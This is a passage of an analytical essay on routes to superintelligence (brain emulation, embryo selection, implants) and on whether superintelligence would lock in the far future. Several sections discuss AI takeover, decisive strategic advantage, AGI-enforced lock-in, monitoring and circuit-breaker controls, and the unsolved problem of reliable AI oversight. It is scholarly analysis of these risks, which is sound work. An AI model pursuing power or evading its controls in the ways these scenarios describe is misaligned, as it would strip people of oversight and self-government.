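In March 2026, Andregg announced in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (2026) that the company Eon Systems had connected a fly's connectome to a simulated body, with "91% behavior accuracy". The accompanying video showed a virtual fly walking towards food, stopping to clean itself, and eating. Two days later, the company explained its work in *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (Eon Systems, 2026), which does not repeat the 91% figure.

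The brain model came from research published in 2024 and has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections. Each model neuron adds up its incoming signals, gradually loses charge, and fires when the total passes a threshold. When the virtual fly touched sugar, the software activated the taste neurons. Every 15 milliseconds, the software read the activity of a few output neurons and used it to steer the body.

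A real fly has more than a thousand neurons that carry commands from its brain to its body. Eon Systems used only a few of these in its simulated fly, and its staff set by hand how strongly each one affected turning or speed. The brain model influenced when the fly turned, groomed or ate, but controllers already trained to imitate real flies produced the leg movements. The model's visual signals affected behaviour so little that Eon called them "decorative". Hunger, hormones and learning were largely missing.

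Sandberg and Bostrom use the term "functional brain emulation" only for software that produces a substantial range of the activity typical of the species. Eon's fly does not meet that definition. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, conceded in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that it was "not a full blown copy of a fly". An emulation of an individual fly would also have to preserve its particular memories and habits, which nobody has attempted.

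In *The digital sphinx*, Bing Wen Brunton and her colleagues at the University of Washington attached a simulated worm connectome to a virtual fly body and used reinforcement learning to train an artificial network to translate between the two. The fly walked, although worms have no legs. A video of realistic walking is therefore very weak evidence that the brain model is right, because the trained parts of the simulation can produce most of the movement.

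The experiment's reviewers pointed out that the team hadn't tried a randomly connected network in place of the worm's brain. They also noted that worms crawl rhythmically, so their circuits might really help produce a walking rhythm. Nor does the experiment show that Eon's brain model is useless. The 2024 research had already used the same model to predict which neurons take part in feeding and grooming, and those predictions are better evidence for the model than the video is.

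More fly demonstrations followed the release of the male connectome in September 2026, including flies that appeared to play computer games. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) examined the demonstrations whose code he could find and concluded that most did not connect sensation to movement in a complete loop. The creator of one game-playing fly said it was overtrained on a single track and couldn't handle others.

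### From a copied brain to superintelligence

A perfect emulation of an ordinary person would have ordinary human intelligence. To become superintelligent, it would need to run faster, work alongside many copies, or change.

Speed is the most straightforward. Running an emulated brain a thousand times as fast takes a thousand times as many operations per second, and the parts of the computer have to communicate a thousand times as quickly. If the model updates every millisecond of brain time, each step would have to finish in a microsecond, during which light travels 300 metres. At ten thousand times human speed, light could travel only 30 metres during each step. Signals between distant parts of a real brain take several milliseconds, so the corresponding signals in the computer could take several steps to arrive, but the machine would still have to be compact.

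Copying an emulated brain would remove most of the need to educate each new one, just as copying an AI model avoids training it again. Combining what the copies learned afterwards would be harder than combining what copies of a neural network learn during training, because nobody knows how to merge the memories of two brains that have had different experiences.

Editing an emulated brain could in principle produce a qualitatively better mind. Researchers might add neurons to a region of a copy or alter how its synapses change, test the result, and keep whatever worked. If the copy ran at a thousand times human speed, a year-long test would take about nine hours. However, researchers who had copied a brain without understanding it would have little idea what to change, and most random changes to a working brain probably make it worse. The copies might also be conscious people, in which case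 many of these experiments would be indefensible.

### Hanson's economy of copied workers

The economist Robin Hanson worked out what emulations would do to an economy, most fully in his 2016 book *The Age of Em* ("em" is his word for an emulated person). He assumes that emulation arrives before other kinds of human-level AI, that nobody understands ems well enough to redesign them much, and that employers compete freely.

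Suppose an em costs $10,000 a year to run and employers pay $60,000 for its work. Whoever makes another copy gains $50,000 a year, so people keep making copies until competition pushes pay down to about $10,000. If hardware then becomes half as expensive, pay halves too. Today a shortage of skilled engineers can last for years, because new engineers take decades to grow up and train. With ems, the shortage would end as soon as someone bought more computers.

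Most ems would be copies of the people best at the work, probably fewer than a thousand of them. Ordinary people would lose nearly all their jobs, since they would need far more than $10,000 a year to live. Hanson expects them to live well on investments in the growing economy, but this would help only people who own investments or whose governments redistribute the gains.

Brain emulation would make output grow much faster because workers could be manufactured. Investors can already build more machines, but each additional machine is less useful without more people to operate it. If factories can make the workers too, owners can reinvest their profits in both. Hanson thinks the economy might double about every month, compared with about every 20 years at 3.5% annual growth.

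His figure comes partly from history. By his estimates, the world economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people lived by foraging, every thousand years once they farmed, and every 15 years in the industrial era. The first transition made doubling about 250 times as fast, and the second about 67 times. Another speedup of similar size would cut the doubling time from 15 years to between three weeks and three months. Two transitions are very little to extrapolate from, and the estimates for prehistoric economies are rough.

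Monthly doubling also needs physical production to keep up. Twelve doublings multiply output about 4,000 times in a year. If electricity use grew in proportion, an em economy that started with one gigawatt would use about four terawatts a year later, more than the world's average electricity generation of around 3.5 terawatts. Fast ems could design a power station quickly, but people or machines would still have to build it. I expect wages would start to fall well before growth came near Hanson's pace, because cheap copies alone would be enough to lower them.

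Law and market power could change who benefits. Governments might ban copying without consent, limit the number of copies or set a minimum wage for ems. Hanson argues that places with looser rules would quickly outgrow the rest, but this assumes that stricter places would not stop them. A company that owned the only scan of an outstanding engineer might charge far more than the cost of running it, although competition from scans of engineers almost as good would limit the price.

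Most of the argument about wages doesn't depend on brain emulation. Any software that does a person's job and costs less than the person's pay would have the same effect on wages. Hanson's analysis could therefore be useful even if nobody ever builds an emulation.

### Choosing among embryos

Fertility clinics often create several embryos and choose one to transfer. In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), Carl Shulman and Bostrom calculated what parents would gain if they chose by predicted intelligence.

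They assumed that the genetic component of IQ has a standard deviation of 7.5 points among embryos from the same parents. IQ scores have a standard deviation of 15, or a variance of 225. If the summed effects of individual genes account for half of this variance, and half of that genetic variance occurs between siblings, the variance among the embryos is about 56, which gives a standard deviation of 7.5.

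The best of ten random draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so with perfect prediction the gain is 1.54 × 7.5, or about 11.5 points. Choosing from a hundred embryos would raise the gain only to about 19 points, because each additional embryo is less likely to beat the best so far.

Real prediction is much less accurate. It uses a polygenic score, which adds up the tiny estimated effects of very many genetic variants. In a 2018 study of over a million people, James Lee and colleagues produced scores that explained 7–10% of the variance in cognitive performance, compared with the 50% that perfect prediction would explain in the example above. The gain from selection is proportional to the square root of the variance explained. At 10%, selecting the best of ten embryos would gain 11.5 × √(10/50), or about 5 points.

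Even that figure is probably too high. Polygenic scores predict differences between siblings less accurately than differences between strangers, because some of their accuracy comes from differences between families, such as wealth and education.

| Accuracy of the score | Best of 5 | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 8.7 points | 11.5 points | 18.8 points |
| Explains 10% of variance in IQ | 3.9 points | 5.2 points | 8.4 points |
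| The same score, with a third less effect between siblings | 2.6 points | 3.4 points | 5.6 points |

Companies have since claimed better results. The Guardian reported in 2024 that Heliospect Genomics was promising customers a gain of more than six IQ points from choosing among ten embryos. A polygenic score would have to explain about 13.5% of the variance in IQ, and be just as accurate when comparing siblings, to produce a six-point gain. That is possible, but a company selling the test has a reason to be optimistic.

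Small gains in average IQ have a larger effect at the extremes. If selected children averaged five IQ points more, with the same spread of scores, nearly three times as many of them would score above 145. But if parents used selection for only 1% of births, the total number of people above 145 would rise by only about 2%. The effect on research would also take decades, since a child selected in 2027 would be starting a research career in the early 2050s.

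Shulman and Bostrom also considered shortening the wait between generations by repeating selection in the laboratory. Technicians would turn cells from the best embryo into eggs and sperm, use these to make new embryos, and select again. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that five rounds of choosing the best of ten embryos might raise IQ by up to 65 points if the genetic prediction were perfect. At today's accuracy, the gain would be less than half of that, and a score based on ordinary people might become unreliable for combinations of genes that no living person has. No child has yet been born from one such round, and any child born after the last round would still have to grow up.

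### Connecting brains to computers

Brain implants can already help paralysed people. In 2023, two research groups used implants to turn attempted speech into text at 62 and 78 words per minute. Healthy people speak at about 150 words per minute, so these implants would offer little to someone who can already talk.

Supporters of enhancement hope that a faster connection to computers would let people think together with them. Bostrom objected that the eyes already supply far more information than anyone can understand, so getting information into the brain isn't the problem. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated that people's actions, from typing to solving a Rubik's cube, convey only about ten bits per second, while about a billion bits per second enter through the senses. If thought itself is that slow, most of a faster connection's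 capacity would go unused.

The comparison is less conclusive than it appears, because it measures what people do, and a person might consider many possibilities before making one simple move. An implant might also help by taking over part of the thinking. But it would then have to exchange ideas with a brain that represents them in its own way, and most of the intelligence would be in the computer, which could work without the surgery.

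### How far behind these routes are

Researchers have not yet emulated a worm convincingly, while laboratories already use learned AI for much of their programming and some of their research. Far fewer people work on emulation, with Zanichelli and colleagues estimating that fewer than 500 worldwide do so directly. Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts a human emulation a few decades away. Eon plans to emulate a mouse within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. Only a fraction of 1% of the mouse brain has been mapped in detail, so Eon would need either an extraordinary increase in mapping or statistical guesswork to fill in nearly all the wiring.

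AI could shorten these times, and it has already sped up the tracing of neurons. It might also design better experiments and infer how synapses behave from their appearance. Imaging is harder for AI to speed up because it requires so much microscope time. The Wellcome Trust's plan for the mouse brain would keep 20 electron microscopes running for about five years. Images of a human brain would take up at least 2,000 times as much storage, so scanning one in the same time at similar resolution would require at least 40,000 microscopes. Expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue until cheaper light microscopes can see the details, might greatly reduce this number. Faster research would help genetic selection even less, because better predictors wouldn't shorten the time children take to grow up.

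*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that emulation faces different technical bottlenecks from deep learning, so a stall in deep learning need not stop it. AI that was good at tracing neurons but poor at original research would speed up emulation without making it redundant. Such AI would also leave decades to settle whether an emulation would be safer than learned AI and what rights the emulation should have.

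## The argument that superintelligence would settle the long-run future

Superintelligence could arrive by any of these routes and still have little effect on the distant future. Steam power transformed daily life, but nobody can say how Britain industrialising before China will affect the year 10,000. The argument that superintelligence would be different has five premises. Its conclusion is that the arrival of superintelligence would determine much of what happens in the far future, so influencing its arrival is among the most important things people alive now could do.

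| Premise | What it claims | What follows if it alone is false |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival | Somebody will build superintelligence | There is no such event to settle anything |
| Power | Its capability turns into power over events | It is a brilliant adviser in a world that other forces still run |
| Persistence | Some of its effects last for a very long time | It causes an upheaval that later events erase |
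| Contingency | Which effects last is not fixed in advance | The future is settled, but it would have turned out the same whatever anyone did |
| Weight | The far future matters a great deal | The future is settled, but people today have little reason to care |

In each row, four premises hold and the conclusion still fails, so the argument needs all five. If someone gave each of the four factual premises an 80% chance, assuming the ones above it were true, the chance that all four were true would be only 41%. A 41% chance of settling the far future would still deserve a great deal of attention, but at 50% for each premise the chance falls to about 6%.

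### Whether anyone will build it

The argument for expecting superintelligence is that there are several routes to it and nobody has found an obstacle that blocks all of them. That doesn't show that anyone will succeed. Genewein and colleagues claim only that they can't rule out a continued acceleration of AI progress.

A more basic objection is that the idea of superintelligence is confused. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call it "incoherent as usually conceptualized" in *AI as Normal Technology*, a widely discussed 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect large effects. But they deny that species and machines can be ranked on a single scale of intelligence, and they see no useful sense in which AI could be more intelligent than people using AI.

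The test that Genewein and colleagues propose doesn't need a single scale, because a system passes if it beats tens of thousands of experts at their own problems. But those experts have only the technology of 2010, so a system could pass easily and still do no better than a team of people equipped with AI of the same generation. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept that such a system was possible and deny that it had surpassed what people can do with AI. Much of the disagreement is therefore about who would control these systems.

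### From capability to power

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called a lead large enough to let its holder take control of the world a "decisive strategic advantage". According to *What is lock-in?*, the result could be a singleton, Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency might be an AI system, a dictator or a democratic world government.

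Whether the leading project gains such an advantage depends heavily on how fast AI is improving and how far behind its rivals are. Effective compute has recently grown tenfold a year, so a laboratory six months ahead has about three times as much as its nearest competitor. If automated research made progress ten times as fast and the competitor stayed six months behind, the gap would be 100,000-fold. The competitor might narrow that gap by stealing the leader's models or automating its own research.

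Chan and colleagues argue that checks on power work only while nobody can vastly out-think and outmanoeuvre everyone else. A state might turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace, and fear of this might tempt its rivals to strike first. A small group with secret access to the best systems might use them to persuade key officials. Even dictators have depended on soldiers and officials who could refuse their orders, but in the longer run, a government that automated its main functions would need fewer people's cooperation to take or keep power.

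Narayanan and Kapoor think the usual argument confuses intelligence with power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. People today are biologically almost the same as their distant ancestors but far more powerful, because they have accumulated knowledge and tools. On this view, a more capable AI system doesn't automatically gain power, and people have many ways to withhold it. Engineers can restrict a system to the data and tools it needs for a task, monitor what it does and install circuit breakers that stop it at a preset limit. Narayanan and Kapoor expect businesses to want such controls because poorly controlled AI makes too many expensive mistakes. For example, among driverless-car companies, the cautious Waymo has done well, while the more aggressive Cruise lost its licence and fell behind.

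Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to spread slowly where people do want it. Electricity barely showed up in productivity figures for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and working methods. AlphaZero mastered chess by playing against itself for a few hours. Driverless cars also improve with experience, but they took over two decades because mistakes on the road are dangerous. In a follow-up essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they add that self-improving AI would not remove these limits, because many of them lie outside the system. For example, regulators would still require drug trials. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, similarly criticise writers who assume that AGI will dissolve human institutions.

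Slow adoption is a good reason to doubt that AI will suddenly transform the whole economy, but a much weaker reason to doubt that it could concentrate power. An army doesn't have to wait for farms and hospitals to adopt AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis, which is a serious gap in a reply to Bostrom. Destructive uses can also spread without anyone choosing to adopt them. Chan and colleagues point out that a virus copies itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each patient. Finally, oliviahelens argues in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that a slow start need not mean later effects will be slow.

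The idea that power comes from tools can also support the premise. If power does come from tools, a small group with much better AI than everyone else would also have much more power, even if the AI never escaped the group's control. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that concentrated power is dangerous, which is one reason they recommend decentralisation.

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially in teams, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. In their view, people are already close to the limit that chance sets on such forecasts. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that there was no evolutionary reason for people to be nearly perfect forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that they were comparing AI with trained people who have good data and software, and that these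 people will keep improving. A fair test would therefore need to specify in advance which tools the human team could use.

Genewein and colleagues say that superintelligence would not be omnipotent, and that nobody can be certain it could cure ageing or rearrange matter at will. This barely weakens the power premise, because controlling people doesn't require unlimited control over matter. History gives a better reason for doubt. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it did not take over the world. It had few bombs at first, and a war of conquest would have been ruinous. Someone with a large lead in AI might have less ruinous options, such as disabling a rival's weapons, but might still choose not to use them.

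### How long the effects could last

Suppose a change makes the world better, but the yearly benefit shrinks by a constant fraction each year. The total benefit over all time is the first-year benefit divided by that fraction. At a decay rate of 1%, the total equals 100 years of the full benefit, and at 0.01% it equals 10,000 years.

| Yearly decay | Total, in years of the full benefit | Left after 100 years | Left after 1,000 years | Left after 10,000 years |
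|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 37% | 0.004% | Practically nothing |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 99% | 90% | 37% |

According to the washing-out objection, the effects of present actions decay too quickly to matter in the far future. Rulers die and their successors want other things, and wars or new inventions overturn much of what remains. If an action's influence shrank by 10% each generation, only about 1.5% would remain after forty generations, or roughly a thousand years.

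People who accept this objection often make an exception for human extinction, since later events can't bring humanity back. The philosopher William MacAskill disputes that exception in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He thinks that if people died out but most other mammals survived, another species would probably build a civilisation eventually. If none did, he thinks there is around a 50% chance that aliens would settle this part of the universe. If both chances were 50%, preventing human extinction would raise the chance of any civilisation existing here by only a quarter as much as it would if neither replacement were possible.

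Preventing extinction would then mostly affect who lives here, so anyone who calls it good for the long run has to judge that humanity's future would be better than the future of whoever replaced us. An AI takeover raises the same issue, because the AI would probably build its own civilisation. MacAskill sees no strong reason why someone willing to make those judgements should refuse to compare futures run by different groups of people.

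His main reply to the objection is that the causes of past upheaval may end. A roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins, but it always comes to rest. People have had little control over the distant future because they die, can't determine the next generation's values and can't set up institutions that reliably carry out their wishes after their death. AGI could remove all three limits. If the decay rate in the table stayed at 1% a year for another century and then dropped to 0.01%, about 37% of a benefit that began today would survive the century. Its total value would be about 3,700 years, compared with 100 if decay stayed at 1%.

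Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman explain how this could happen in *AGI and Lock-in*, which MacAskill summarises. They count a feature of the world as locked in once people's uncertainty about how it will turn out in the long run has fallen from notable to much lower. A locked-in feature can still change. For example, a society certain to alternate between booms and busts for ever would be locked in to that pattern.

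Suppose one government dominates the world and wants its constitution to remain in force indefinitely. It trains an AGI whose goal is to enforce the constitution, and designs every military and police robot to obey it. The government stores copies of the original AGI in many places. As the AGIs in daily use learn and change, the government can run one of these copies to check that they still have the same goal. MacAskill compares this to conjuring the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what the US Constitution means.

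Preserving the copies would be fairly easy. If ten storage sites each had an independent 1% chance of failing in a given year, and engineers replaced any lost copies at the end of each year, the chance of losing all ten in the same year would be one in 10^20. A war might destroy several sites at once, but building more sites, farther apart, would reduce that risk.

Giving the AGI exactly the intended goal would be much harder, and nobody yet knows how to do it reliably. The original copy might also have to judge successors with centuries of extra experience and much greater abilities, and Chan and colleagues call reliable oversight by AI an unsolved challenge. The constitution would have to work in situations that its drafters never imagined. Even if these problems defeated the government's plan, the long-run future could still be settled, because an AGI with the wrong goal might be just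 as hard to dislodge.

MacAskill also describes ways for values to persist through people. A dictator might stop his own ageing, or become software and fill the army with copies of himself. Governments could choose the values of new AI systems, and perhaps of children, so that the whole population sincerely supported its rulers. People might also alter their own minds, for instance to make their faith immune to evidence. Social pressure might be enough to make them do this, even without a dictator.

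Outsiders and new inventions could still disrupt any of these arrangements. MacAskill therefore expects effects to last longest where one power dominates the world, or where defence is so much easier than attack that nobody can conquer anyone else. They would also last longer if society had already made nearly every possible discovery.

Robin Hanson is unconvinced. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (Overcoming Bias), he argues that lock-in would require a power with stable values to take over and impose its will everywhere forever. The only scenario that seems to him even remotely capable of this is Bostrom's very sudden takeoff, which he doubts. Even then, he adds, the power would face competition from aliens in about a billion years.

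The aliens make little practical difference, because a billion years is 100,000 times the largest total in the table. Hanson's doubt about the takeover is more serious, and MacAskill has only a partial answer to it. Individual countries could lock in their own institutions without a global ruler, and two countries could sign a treaty that AGIs enforce on both sides. But a country's institutions last only while it has enough power to defend them, so lock-in without a global ruler requires either a stable balance between countries or the eventual dominance of one.

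In Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*, Holden Karnofsky names lock-in as one of the weakest parts of his own case that this could be the most important century, and calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

Nobody can measure the decay rate of institutions that don't exist yet, but uncertainty about it can make the expected total larger. Suppose there is a 99% chance that the rate is 1% a year and a 1% chance that it is one in a million. The expected total is about 10,100 years, and all but 99 of those years come from the unlikely case. The result depends almost entirely on a guess about a small probability. If the chance of very slow decay were 0.1% instead of 1%, the total would drop to about 1,100 years.

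### Whether the outcome could have been different

An effect can last for a million years without anyone deserving credit or blame for it, if it would have happened anyway. MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, separate this question from the others with a formula. Let T be how long some state of affairs lasts after a given event, ΔT the extra duration due to the event, and ΔV the extra value due to it. Then:

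ΔV = (ΔV/ΔT) × T × (ΔT/T)

The three parts are significance, persistence and contingency. Significance is the value that the state of affairs adds per unit of extra time, persistence is its duration, and contingency is the share of the duration that depends on the event. The formula is true by definition because the durations cancel, but it lets people estimate each part separately.

In one worked example, a state of affairs is worth 1, 2, 4 and 8 units in four successive periods. An event makes it exist in all four periods instead of only the middle two. Significance is 4.5 (the average of 1 and 8, the values of the two added periods), persistence is 4 and contingency is a half. The product is 9, the total value of the added periods.

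Suppose that a company's early lead in superintelligence lets it set up a form of government that makes the world better by one unit a year and lasts 10,000 years. If nobody else would ever have set it up, contingency is 1 and the lead is worth 10,000 units. But if a rival would have set up the same government ten years later, and it would have ended on the same date, contingency is 0.001 and the lead is worth only ten units.

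MacAskill and colleagues warn that multiplying an outcome's average persistence (how long it lasts) by its average contingency (how much it depends on a given event) can give badly wrong answers. For example, there might be two equally likely cases. In one, the outcome lasts for 10,000 years but would have happened anyway. In the other, it depends entirely on the event but lasts for only 100 years. Average persistence is 5,050 years and average contingency is a half, which gives 2,525 years of benefit. The true expected gain is 50 years, because the event makes a difference only in the second case. To avoid the error, they define contingency under uncertainty as the change in expected duration divided by expected duration, which here is about 1%. This matters for superintelligence because the most durable outcomes may be ones that many different starting points would lead to anyway.

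People who expect convergence believe roughly that the final outcome can last indefinitely, but that early decisions don't affect what it is. Convergence differs from washing out because the outcome can last. If there are correct answers to moral questions, or if everyone who thought clearly for long enough would agree, superintelligent advisers might lead very different societies to the same values. Competition could also produce convergence. If many groups compete for long enough, those that are best at growing and fighting will displace the rest, whatever each group valued at the start.

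MacAskill thinks moral convergence is far from assured. According to *Summary of William MacAskill’s “Better Futures”*, he argues that the best possible future is probably a narrow target that humanity would have to aim at deliberately and could very well miss. Wise advisers can help only people who are willing to change their minds. Someone who wants to obey a particular religious teacher, and wants to keep that desire, may never reconsider it. If such people hold power when their values become permanent, better arguments may come too late to change those values.

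Competition is a harder problem for the argument because, if it continues, it may lead different starting points to the same outcome. If a dominant power or very strong defences end competition, early differences can last, but only because somebody has already gained a great deal of power and kept it. Contingency therefore depends partly on the power premise, so someone who doubts that AI could concentrate power should also be less confident that early choices would shape the far future.

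Even if people can influence the long-run future, they may also be unable to tell which changes would improve it. MacAskill, for example, thinks that whether the United States or China comes to dominate the world after the creation of superintelligence would affect the expected value of the far future. A sceptic could agree that this matters enormously and still not know which result would be better. The difficulty is smallest for outcomes that nearly everyone would consider terrible, such as a permanent tyranny.

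MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. Variance is measured in squared units, so a fall of a third would reduce the standard deviation, a typical distance from the average, by only about 18%. The estimate is a personal judgement, and it leaves most of the uncertainty in place, so even one of the argument's best-known defenders is claiming much less than that superintelligence would settle everything.

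### How much the far future counts

The Earth should remain habitable for hundreds of millions of years. If civilisation lasts for even a small part of that time, most people who will ever live have not been born yet. Supporters of the argument add that suffering is no less bad because it happens later, and conclude that the far future matters much more in total than the present century.

Some people reject this and count benefits for less simply because they come later. The arithmetic is the same as for decay. At a discount rate of 1% a year, a permanent benefit is worth 100 times one year of that benefit, and the first 500 years account for more than 99% of the total. A tyranny that lasted a million years would then be hardly any worse than one that lasted 500, so this view alone would defeat the argument.

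The usual reply is that the view has unacceptable consequences. At a discount rate of 1% a year, one death today would outweigh 20,000 deaths a thousand years from now. It makes sense to give less weight to a benefit that might never arrive, but the decay rate already allows for that.

Other critics deny that it is good for people to come into existence, however happy they would be. For them, the argument loses much of its force where it concerns extinction, because they have much less reason to regret an empty future. It keeps more of its force where it concerns lasting oppression, because they can still object to a future full of people living under tyranny.

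Another worry is that tiny probabilities of enormous outcomes could justify almost any sacrifice. If a one-in-a-billion chance of influencing a trillion lives counts for as much as saving a thousand people for certain, speculative efforts could always take priority over people who need help now. This is a good reason not to rest the argument on guesses like the 0.1% and 1% figures for slow decay. The worry would be much less pressing if the chance of lasting effects were around one in ten, so the factual premises matter a great deal.

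### What survives without an explosion, or with fewer premises

The power premise would be weakened most if there were no intelligence explosion. Rivals would have more time to catch up, and Chan and colleagues note that the spread of technology could help preserve checks on power. AI might also become superhuman at cyberattacks or mathematics long before it was superhuman at everything, which would give governments some warning. One company or country would be much less likely to gain a decisive advantage. Power could still become concentrated slowly, however, because a government that replaced its soldiers and officials with AI over thirty years would end up needing as little cooperation from its people as one that did so in three.

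The other premises depend less on speed. Scaling could lead to superintelligence gradually, and the moral importance of the far future doesn't depend on how fast AI improves. But MacAskill assumes that AGI would speed up technology enough for society to go through many of the relevant developments within years or decades. At a slower pace, people would have longer to notice and resist attempts at lock-in, though a method of enforcement that took fifty years to develop could last just as long as one that took five. A slow transition would also leave more chances for elections, laws and accidents to change the result, which might make it more contingent.

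Weaker conclusions follow if only some of the premises are true. Someone who accepts the premises of arrival and power but expects the effects to fade should still prepare for an enormous upheaval, for the sake of the people who would live through it. Someone who also accepts persistence but expects different paths to converge on the same outcome would have little hope of changing that outcome, though people's actions might still affect its timing and the suffering along the way. Someone who cares only about the next hundred years could accept every factual premise and still have good reason to prevent a permanent dictatorship, because its first victims might already be alive.

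Lock-in could happen without superintelligence. To lock in its rule, a government might need only human-level AI systems that reliably followed orders, and enough of them to replace the people who could refuse. This version of the argument drops the most speculative part of the arrival premise, but it still assumes that AGI is possible and that somebody could control it.

Narayanan and Kapoor's account is compatible with much of this. They describe a world with far more advanced AI than today's and say they don't know what would come after it. They compare predicting that to foreseeing electricity and computers at the start of the Industrial Revolution, and think people will be better able to prepare once such a world exists. Waiting until then would be reasonable if their slow timetable also applied to armies and governments. But those institutions might be the first to attempt lock-in,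 and the analysis doesn't cover military AI.

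## How the route changes the outcome

Two superintelligences with the same abilities could leave people in very different positions, depending on how they came about. One might emerge from a few months of secret work inside a company, the other after years of visible factory building. The table compares the routes on five points. Its entries are judgements, many of them contested. Collectives of AI systems have no row because most of the entries would depend on what kind of AI the members are.

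| Route | Warning time | Concentration of power | Can people understand and direct it? | Values it starts with | Moral standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling without an explosion | Years | Moderate | Partly | Learned from human text, then shaped by developers | Unknown |
| Software explosion | Months | Potentially very high | Less and less, as AI does the research | Shaped partly by earlier AI systems | Unknown |
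| Explosion that needs new chips or factories | Years | Lower at first | The same problem, with more time to work on it | Shaped partly by earlier AI systems | Unknown |
| Whole brain emulation | Years, then perhaps a sudden finish | Potentially very high | Familiar behaviour, obscure workings | Those of the person scanned | Probably that of a person |
| Genetic selection and implants | Mostly decades | Low | About as well as people understand each other | Those of ordinary people | That of a person |

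### How much warning people would get

One of three risks that Chan and colleagues see in an intelligence explosion is that capabilities could grow faster than society can steer them or adapt to them. If a software explosion ran at ten times the recent pace, AI would make twenty years' worth of progress at that recent pace while a legislature spent two years passing a law. The danger is greatest where attackers need little beyond software and defenders need factories, clinics and trained staff. Defenders are better placed against cyberattacks because they can use AI too, but an organisation that takes weeks to approve a software update loses much of that benefit. The order of discoveries also matters, because a model that can help design a pathogen might arrive before its developers know how to prevent misuse.

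Chan and colleagues also suggest there may be more time, because even a generally superhuman system would have to wait for experiments, specialised materials and regulators, and so might not speed up technology very much. These delays are more reassuring about new drugs and machines than about cyberattacks or persuasion, which need very little from the physical world.

An intelligence explosion that needed new chips or factories would be easier to see coming than one driven by better algorithms, because outsiders can watch construction sites but see little of a company's internal research. Forethought notes that strategists have paid relatively little attention to futures in which significantly superhuman AI arrives only after long delays and industrial expansion.

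Emulation would probably give years of notice too, since somebody would presumably emulate a mouse before a person. The last step could still be abrupt. A model brain that lacks one essential mechanism may do no useful work, and adding the mechanism could enable it to do skilled work on every computer its owner can rent. Bostrom found no clear reason why emulation should lead to a slower takeoff than AI. According to a note in *Superintelligence 27*, a summary of his chapter on which technologies to encourage, emulation is unusually likely to advance abruptly.

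### Who would control an explosion

Forethought's article on the three types of intelligence explosion, by Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, connects each type to a different group of owners. If better software is enough, whoever starts with the most chips and the best algorithms needs nobody else's help. Most AI computing power and most leading developers are in the United States, so one country or even one company could pull far ahead. If the explosion also needs better chips, the leader depends on suppliers in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. If it needs new factories too, then mining, construction and energy matter more, and countries that can expand their industry quickly, such as China and Saudi Arabia, play a larger part.

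This account is convincing about who would take part, but less reliable as a forecast of who would end up with power. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by only four months, so a software explosion might not favour the leader for long. Even a lead that short could matter a great deal if AI were improving ten times as fast. But if the explosion faded early, followers might catch up before the leader had turned its advantage into weapons or factories. The government of the country where a company's data centres are located could also take control of them.

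An industrial explosion, meanwhile, could concentrate power after all. Davidson explores how in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). Once AI and robots do all the work, a country can use its output to make more workers, and its growth rate may rise as its economy gets bigger. In the simplest version, output after time t is

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is starting output and k is a constant. Suppose one bloc starts with 60% of world output and everyone else has 40%, with no trade or copying between them. By the time the bloc's output has risen 16-fold, the others' output has risen only 2.7-fold, and the bloc has 90% of the total. If both economies grew exponentially at the same rate, the split would stay at 60 to 40. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to accelerate growth significantly.

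The leader needs more than half of world output to do this, because otherwise the remaining countries could trade with each other and outgrow it. The United States has about a quarter, and together with its allies it already has more than half. Davidson notes that Britain's share rose eightfold in the industrial revolution, and says a similar rise would take the American share to about 70%. Multiplying the ratio of American output to everyone else's by eight gives 73%, while multiplying the share itself by eight would give an impossible 200%.

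No country can make everything it needs, so breaking off trade would sharply reduce output. In Davidson's example, a sudden break cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level, which leaves their shares of world output unchanged. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* estimates that a fully automated economy would double its physical output about once a year. At that rate, the leader would make up the loss in about 19 months.

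Copying is a more serious obstacle. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn more by advising manufacturers in countries such as Germany on how to build robots there. To stop this, the American government would have to block profitable sales by its own companies. Davidson tentatively concludes that a leading country could outgrow the rest, but only with a concerted effort to keep its technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely version is a coalition led by the United States that extends today's export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. A commenter under *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* on the forum LessWrong expects leaks to fall sharply once AI runs the laboratories, because no human employees would know the secrets. That might protect algorithms, but buyers could still learn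 how a robot is built by taking it apart.

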